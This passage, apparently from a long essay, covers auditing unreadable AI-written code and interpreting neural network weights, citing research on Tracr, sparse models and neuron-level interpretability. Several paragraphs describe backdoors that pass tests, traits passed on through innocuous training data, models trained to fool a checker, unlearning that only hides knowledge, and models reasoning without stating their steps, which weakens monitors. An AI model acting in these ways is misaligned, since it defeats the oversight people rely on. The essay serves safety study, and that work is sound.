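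The weak point of this proposal is that the person who owns the decision can do little to prevent the failures they take the blame for if they approve dozens of changes a day without reading them. Osmani mentions a post, seen by more than eight million people, in which an engineer at a large company described spending the day approving code that nobody reads. Osmani treats it as an example of what happens when a company stops reading code before it has built other checks. In Kerner's survey, only 14% of respondents said their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

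Others expect readable code to disappear altogether. They compare programming to chess and Go, where programs first imitated people and later, by playing against themselves, found moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. AI writes tidy functions with sensible names because it learned from human code. If developers train it mainly to produce programs that run fast and pass tests, it may stop writing this way. People would then treat programs somewhat like natural objects, testing their behaviour without being able to follow their workings, and would rely on AI to change or explain them.

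The comparison is imperfect because a chess game has a clear winner, whereas a program can pass every test and still contain a backdoor. Readable structure also helps AI. In the brainfuck experiments, GPT-5.4 xhigh solved far more problems when it could write generators. As long as names and functions help a model keep track of its own work, training for results alone rewards keeping them, but the ones it uses may stop being helpful to people.

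### The forecast that AI would write binaries

Elon Musk has predicted a much faster change. Reuters' *Musk reorganizes xAI after SpaceX merger and ahead of blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that he told a meeting of his company xAI in February 2026 that people would stop bothering with coding, "maybe even by the end of this year". He said AI would create the binary (an executable file of machine code) directly. If that happened, every new program would be about as hard to read as one in a Turing tarpit.

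*Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error* (2026) raises two kinds of objection, the first about cost and reliability. A compiler turns source code into a binary in a fraction of a second, for a fraction of a cent, and gives the same result each time. A language model would have to produce millions of pieces of output without an error, because one wrong byte can crash the program or open a security hole.

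The other kind concerns what people lose without source code. They can no longer compare two versions line by line, trace a crash to a particular line or compile the same program for a different processor. They can still test a binary, decompile it or check a proof about it, so the article goes too far in saying that code review would become impossible. But these methods are all harder than reading the source.

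Better models could weaken the objections about cost and reliability. But the software engineer Glauber Costa, quoted in the article, argues that an AI better at compiling than today's compilers would write a new compiler and use that from then on. The brainfuck experiments support his argument, since the strongest agents wrote generators without being told to.

Musk continues to say that AI will do away with source code. GRYOnline.pl's *„Pozbyć się kodu źródłowego” to według Elona Muska kolejny krok AI* reports that critics fear people will lose control over AI and no longer know how programs work. At the end of August, Musk predicted that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, regards this as a 2024 forecast with a later date, though neither version was specifically about binaries.

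With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the change Musk described has not happened. Anthropic measures Claude's output in lines of source code, and the engineers in the November survey were struggling with more pull requests. An AI may well be able to write small binaries directly, but the tools companies use still produce text that people can read.

### Keeping the source

Auditors can therefore still require a readable source. The simplest rule is to keep whatever produced the final file. For Opus's brainfuck adder, this is the Python generator, which an auditor can read and rerun. The same rule works for ordinary source code if the build is reproducible.

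The auditor needs the code that the AI wrote, and the prompt is not an adequate substitute for it. As Osmani notes, an AI does not reliably give the same answer twice, so running the prompt again may produce a different program. The prompt is useful mainly as a record of what somebody wanted.

A stricter rule is to refuse any file that arrives without a source. This would exclude most commercial software, which customers buy without the source code. It would also exclude some harmless programs that never had a source, such as the first "Hello world" program in Malbolge, which was found by a search. A workable version is to accept such a file only if something else justifies it, such as a proof of the relevant property or a sandbox that keeps the file away from anything valuable. An organisation can apply this most easily to code that its own AI agents write, because it can require them to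 hand over the source.

Keeping the source makes an audit possible but doesn't replace it. Linus Åkesson's rigged detector came with clear source code and would have passed this rule. The rule also protects only against files that somebody recognises as programs. The FORCEDENTRY attack came as a picture, and hardly anyone would ask for a picture's source code.

### Matching the check to the authority

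Reviewers can use Osmani's two costs to decide which changes need a careful reading. Suppose that reading a change costs 100 euros of an engineer's time and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching a serious fault. If the fault would cost 10,000 euros to fix, reading saves 10 euros on average, which is less than it costs. If the fault would cost a million euros, reading saves 1,000 euros on average, which is more than it costs. Some failures, such as publishing patients' medical records, can't be undone with any amount of money.

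The damage a failure can do depends largely on what the program is permitted to do, so it often makes sense to restrict its permissions before anyone reads the code. A program that only needs to read a database should not have permission to delete from it. Some engineers in Bappy's study had begun to restrict their AI agents' permissions in this way on their own initiative, without support from their tools or employers.

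This rule can go wrong if authority is defined too narrowly. Åkesson's detector had almost no authority in the narrow sense, but inspectors would have relied on its answer to decide whether a warhead was real. An assessment of authority has to include the decisions that people or other programs will base on the output. It also has to cover whether the limits on a program's authority hold in practice, which they did not in the FORCEDENTRY attack.

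The calculation also assumes that faults are accidental. Someone who hides a flaw on purpose can put it where the rule requires little checking, so a low average error rate is not a good reason to leave a whole category of changes unread.

### Rewarding code that people can check

Developers could also train AI to write code that is easier to review. In an early experiment with school mathematics, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that training a large model only to get the right answers could make its solutions harder to check. They then trained a smaller model to judge whether solutions were correct, and rewarded the large model for correct solutions that the smaller one accepted. In a second role, they rewarded the large model for wrong solutions that fooled the smaller one, which gave the smaller model practice at spotting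 errors.

As this training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the solutions from the first role, even though the reward came from the smaller model rather than a person. They became worse at judging the deliberately misleading solutions. The large model also learned to solve fewer problems than it did when trained for correctness alone.

Code is harder to train on in this way because programs are usually checked with tests, which may miss a backdoor, whereas a school problem has one known answer. One option is to have a weaker model predict what a program does with new inputs, and reward the model that wrote the program when the predictions are right. The weaker model could easily predict the output of a one-line Python sum, but probably not the output of 24,500 bytes of brainfuck. It would also do well on `os.system("ping " + host)` if every input were an ordinary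 address, so the inputs would have to include hostile ones.

Rewarding code merely for looking readable would be a mistake. In the study by Cotroneo and colleagues, ChatGPT and DeepSeek gave their Java functions longer names than people did, averaging about 19 characters compared with 14, but their code had more security flaws. A reward for descriptive names would encourage more of them, whether or not they were accurate.

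Opinions differ on how readable AI-generated code is now. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that many of its staff considered Claude's code worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal to it by mid-2026. In Kerner's survey, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Neither source tested understanding directly, for example by asking engineers to predict what a piece of code would do.

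## Where the comparison with neural network weights holds and fails

An organisation can require its AI agents to write readable source code, but the agents' own behaviour isn't written in readable source code. A language model such as Claude is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of weights, which are numbers set during training. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explained in 2023 that researchers understand exactly the simple arithmetic each neuron does, but not why all this arithmetic leads to the behaviour they see. Someone who opened the brainfuck version of Doom without knowing what it was would have much the same problem.

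### How weights determine the output

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. In one common type, the function replaces negative sums with zero. A single neuron of this type and four weights make a network that outputs the larger of two numbers, a and b:

| Connection | Weight |
|---|---|
| a to the neuron | 1 |
| b to the neuron | −1 |
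| The neuron to the output | 1 |
| b to the output | 1 |

If a is 7 and b is 4, the neuron's sum is 3, and the output is 3 + 4 = 7. If a is 4 and b is 7, the sum is −3, so the neuron passes on 0, and the output is 0 + 7 = 7.

Current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network then multiplies these numbers by weights and adds the results. Each layer also has a step called attention, which copies information between positions in the text in proportions that depend on the weights. The last layer gives every possible next token a score. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

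Brainfuck programs and neural networks both repeat a few simple operations many times, and neither has named parts. For example, the weights 1, −1, 1, 1 can make a small network output the larger of two numbers, but nothing in the list indicates this. Among the tarpits, Domas's single loop is the most similar to a neural network, because it is the same for AES and Minesweeper except for a list of addresses. Likewise, Andrej Karpathy's llama2.c uses about 700 lines of C to run a family of language models that differ only in their weights. An auditor could read all 700 lines without learning what a particular model will do.

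Someone could round the weights to whole numbers and translate the network into brainfuck. The resulting program would be no easier to audit than the weights, and probably no harder.

### No source to recover

The brainfuck version of Doom was generated from a C program, but neural network weights come from training, which is a search, so no readable version of them ever existed. The closest thing to source code is the training program, its data and the random numbers it started from. If a developer keeps all of these, an auditor could in principle repeat the training and compare the new weights with the original ones, as with a reproducible build.

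Retraining a large model to check its weights would be very expensive. Graphics processors also often add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding. Even an exact match would only confirm where the weights came from. A reviewer can trace each part of a brainfuck program to a line in the Python generator that produced it, but a training program mostly consists of instructions for reducing the error in predicting the next token. It could be identical for a model with a hidden backdoor and one without.

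Someone who carefully reads a model's training data instead of its weights can still be misled about what the model learned. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write lists that contained only numbers. They trained a second model, which had the same starting weights as the first, on these lists, and it came to prefer owls too.

### Specifications

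One sentence is enough to specify the brainfuck adder, but nobody has an exact specification of "behave well", which is roughly what people want from a language model.

This difference comes from the task rather than the notation. The four-weight network has an exact specification, and the proof takes two cases. If a is larger than b, the neuron passes on a − b, and adding b gives a. Otherwise it passes on 0, and the output is b. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues also proved properties of larger networks, with 300 neurons each, that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. For example, they proved that the networks they checked never advise that there is no conflict when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Conversely, a brainfuck program that gave people medical advice would lack a full specification, just as a language model does.

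Trained networks are also harder to audit because, even when an exact specification exists, training often produces a network that meets it only most of the time. Such a network cannot be proved correct because it sometimes violates the specification, so the auditor can only estimate how often it is wrong.

Some general safety rules are easy to certify for a neural network. A pass through a transformer can't open a file or write outside its own memory unless the surrounding software has a bug. But the network's permitted output can still cause harm, as with the rigged warhead detector.

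### What small changes do

Deleting the minus sign from the brainfuck adder makes it run forever unless the second number is zero. In the four-weight network, changing the first weight from 1 to 1.01 turns the answer for 7 and 4 into 7.07.

Large networks tolerate much rougher treatment. Developers routinely round weights from 16 bits to 4, which leaves only 16 possible values per weight before scaling, and the models usually lose little quality. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' outputs to zero on every pass raised the model's prediction loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%.

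There are exceptions. Mengxia Yu and colleagues reported in 2024 that removing one particular weight from Llama-7B, out of almost seven billion, destroyed its ability to write sensible text. A model could also lose a rarely used ability completely without much effect on an average loss figure like 2.9%.

This tolerance partly helps an auditor. Researchers can switch off a neuron and see how the model's answers change, whereas a program with a missing command often just fails. Comparing two versions of a model is harder, though, because a short round of extra training may change nearly every weight a little. A list of the differences would then be as long as the model, and most of them would not matter.

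### A single pass always ends

A single pass through a transformer performs a fixed number of multiplications and additions for a text of a given length, whatever the text contains, and then stops. It has no equivalent of brainfuck's bracket loops. Every yes-or-no question about a single pass is therefore decidable by trying all possible inputs. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 texts of only ten tokens, so trying them all is as impractical as testing every input of a large circuit in the no-coincidence conjecture.

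Undecidability and Rice's theorem apply only when the software feeds the network's output back into it without limit or connects the network to unlimited memory. Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló proved in 2019 that transformers can then be Turing-complete. In their construction, the network produces one output for each step of a Turing machine, recording the machine's state, the symbol it writes and the direction the head moves. To read the current cell, the network adds up all the moves so far to get the head's position, then uses attention to look up the symbol last written there.

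The proof depends on assumptions that real models don't meet:

- **Unlimited precision.** The construction marks position n in the text with the fraction 1/n. In 16-bit arithmetic, 1/10,000 and 1/10,001 round to the same number, so the two positions become indistinguishable.
- **Exact attention.** The network has to pick out one earlier position and ignore the rest. Ordinary attention blends information from many positions.
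- **Unlimited length.** The network can take as many steps as the machine needs and look back at all of them. Real models can take in only a limited stretch of text at once.

The mathematicians also chose the weights by hand. Their theorem is about expressive power and doesn't show what a trained model's weights compute.

Later proofs use more realistic assumptions. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal let precision grow only slowly with input length. Under this limit, the network can solve only a limited class of problems in a single pass. If it can first write a polynomial number of intermediate steps (one bounded by a fixed power of the input's length), it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps.

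Dale Schuurmans showed in 2023 that an existing language model becomes Turing-complete when software connects it to an unlimited external memory. With this setup, the model simulated a universal machine with 15 states and two symbols without any change to its weights. The model only had to respond correctly to a small set of prompts, which a short lookup table could also do. In 2024 Schuurmans and colleagues removed the external memory and let Gemini 1.5 Pro keep extending its own text while reading only a small part of it at a time. They checked that it correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a string-rewriting system that can simulate a universal machine.

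The argument about finite brainfuck tapes also applies to a model without unlimited text or memory. Suppose a model always picks the highest-scoring token and can take in only the last million tokens. There are 10^5,000,000 possible texts of that length, so the model must eventually repeat itself, but this could take too long to observe.

These proofs matter less for coding agents than they might seem to, because an agent that can write and run Python already has a Turing-complete language. Each pass through the network ends, but what the agent's programs will do is still undecidable in general.

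### Transformers compiled from known programs

Weights can have a source after all if somebody compiles them. David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released a compiler called Tracr in 2023. It takes programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, and produces weights. In a notation close to RASP, this program counts how often each letter of a word occurs:

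```
same  = select(letters, letters, ==)
count = selector_width(same)
```

The first line compares every letter with every letter in the word, including itself, and marks the pairs that match. The second counts the marks for each letter, which gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 for "hello". Without any training, Tracr turns these lines into attention weights and a few neurons, and gives each variable its own place in the network's lists of numbers.

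An auditor who received only the weights could ask for the two lines of source, compile them with Tracr and check that the resulting weights match. Without the source, a decompiler may help, as Kan's did with Malbolge. In 2024, Hannes Thurnherr and Kaspar Riesen trained a model to turn Tracr's weights back into RASP. It reproduced the original program exactly in over 30% of cases, and more than 70% of its programs behaved the same as the original.

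In 2023, Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen took the opposite approach by restricting a transformer during training so that a tool could convert the finished weights into a Python program. Nobody wrote that program in advance, so training was a search that produced a readable result. The method worked for small tasks such as sorting short lists, but the restricted networks fell behind ordinary ones as the inputs got longer.

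Compiled transformers separate two things that usually go together, the notation and the way a program came about:

| | Translated from readable source | Found by a search |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Claude Opus 4.6's program for adding typed numbers | The self-copying strings that emerged from random bytes |
| Weights | Tracr's letter counter | A language model such as Claude |

For an auditor, Tracr's letter counter is more like the brainfuck adder than like Claude. The self-copying strings are short enough that a patient reader can work out what they do, which is not possible with billions of weights.

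Tracr is useful mainly for testing interpretability tools, which are used to study how neural networks work inside, because the right answer is known in advance. A tool that fails on the letter counter is unlikely to do better on Claude. Success on the letter counter is weaker evidence of how a tool would do on Claude, because Tracr's weights are much tidier than trained ones. Compiling a language model this way would require first writing a program that does what a language model does.

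### Whether the notation is to blame

John Wentworth argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that the alternatives critics of unreadable neural networks often have in mind, such as diagrams of causes and effects, only look more readable. In his example, the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which makes the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram is easy to follow, but the calculations never use its labels. The same mathematics could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, and how these affect a person's sleep.

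Replacing a diagram's labels with random strings leaves the reader as badly off as someone looking for `total` and `tax` in a brainfuck program. Wentworth describes interpretability as finding out what the parts of a model correspond to in the world, which is the same job for an unlabelled diagram as for a network. Labels can even do harm, because a part labelled "tree" may not reliably track trees, yet readers are more likely to assume they understand it than an unlabelled neuron.

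Several people who replied accepted the point about labels but found the title too strong. One objection was about size. A diagram that solves a problem with five unlabelled parts is obviously easier to understand than a network that needs 5,000, but the difference hardly matters if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion. Another objection was that people who use such a diagram already know a procedure for drawing conclusions from it. Researchers would consider it great progress to discover that a network was carrying out this procedure on some huge internal diagram, even one without labels. Wentworth partly accepted this.

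The best reply, I'd have to say on the evidence of compiled transformers, is that the trouble lies in the learning.

People build readable diagrams by hand, and a neural network built by hand is also readable. Supporters of this view cite large hand-built systems such as the Unity game engine and Pixar's rendering software. No single person understands all of either system, but programmers can find and understand any part they need.

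A separate argument, from 2023, is that any system that predicts text as well as a transformer would be hard to read in any notation, because people write about everything and the system must therefore contain a vast number of facts and habits. One critic answered with a thought experiment in which skilled programmers write a chatbot by hand in Python, with a chess engine for chess questions, a rhyme checker for poems and a long list of facts. If they edit one entry so that penguins live in Canada, the chatbot's poems about Canada start to include penguins. The program would be huge, but people could look things up in it. Nobody has written one that performs like a language model, so it remains unclear whether this is possible.

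Very small networks are a better test, because their subject matter is trivial. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents networks that the Alignment Research Center trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. One network, which reads lists of ten numbers, has 16 neurons and 432 weights (16 for input, 256 between the neurons and 160 for output). The Center still doesn't fully understand it despite substantial effort. The largest network it more or less understands has 32 weights.

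The Center's strict standard requires an explanation to predict the network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples, and to leave no more unexplained than the training can account for. Someone who wanted only a rough idea of the network's method might be satisfied much earlier. Still, the task has an exact specification and involves no knowledge of the world, so the subject matter can't fully explain why the network is hard to understand.

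In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which a person can trace. One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In a sparse model, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. Attention later uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text.

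In the sparse models, the parts that performed a set of such tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same prediction loss, so structure matters. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. One of the researchers considers that figure pessimistic, because the team had made little effort to be efficient, but doubts that the method will ever fully match the efficiency of ordinary models.

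### What single neurons do

For years, most researchers thought ordinary networks were hard to read because they had more concepts than neurons and so packed unrelated concepts into the same neuron, an idea called superposition. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to split a model's activity into a larger number of cleaner features, and studied those instead of the neurons.

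Several groups returned to studying neurons directly in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of neurons are as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, so the autoencoders may be unnecessary.

In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks the field misread it. Neurons in newer models can have positive or negative outputs, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". In Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used an older model and weaker tools.

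Many neurons that seem to mix separate jobs have a history that connects those jobs. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether short descriptions of neurons were accurate. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated, but some had a mixture of roles. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second role for tornadoes.

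Research at Anthropic supports the same conclusion. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. In at most about 1% of sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when it fires did not mention John. They also found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, but most of these neurons represent something related to the fact.

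These findings make the comparison with brainfuck closer in one respect. A tool can recognise `[-]` as setting a cell to zero, and apparently a tool can now label most neurons by what they do. In both cases, the auditor has a very long list of small, correctly labelled parts. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and twice as many poles. If 2% to 4% of the poles are not understood, that is between 65,000 and 130,000 poles.

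Not all neurons matter for every token, but the number that do grows with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need per token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At one minute per neuron, a person would need more than two years of full-time work to account for a single token.

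An auditor also needs to know about rare cases, because a description that is right for ordinary text could leave out a phrase that triggers a backdoor. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire's results came from and proposes repeating the tests with gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns new to the model.

A model's neurons can help reveal hidden behaviour when they can be compared with those of an earlier version. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared models' neurons before and after extra training, which in some cases deliberately added a backdoor. This helped an auditor find what the training had added, much as knowing the original voting program helped the students at Rice. The same study examined methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most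 appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, which someone who only tested the model's answers could easily miss. However, the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Translating activity into text

Despite the progress with neurons, two leading groups no longer have full understanding as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, December 2025) describes the change at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's team followed a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to try to break models down into understandable components and describe how these interact, but a complete account has proven difficult. The team now prefers work that can improve safety within about 6 to 18 months.

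One reason for the hurry is that models write down less of their reasoning. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting the steps into words, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss what led to an answer.

Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving easier than explaining its mechanisms. A model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas may represent "Texas" before it prints only "Austin". A method called the Jacobian lens can reveal such intermediate concepts. It estimates how small changes in the numbers at one layer would affect the model's later output, averages this over many positions in many texts, and uses the result to turn the numbers into words.

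Some positions add enough noise to spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups the activity, largely discards groups that give poor readings, and filters out spurious words. In preliminary tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into ordinary sentences.

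Such a translation can show what a model represents while it processes one input, but unlike a decompiler, it doesn't give the auditor a program that covers all inputs. Like a decompiler's guess at a variable name, it can also be plausible but wrong. Even so, Lindsey sees a growing need to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.
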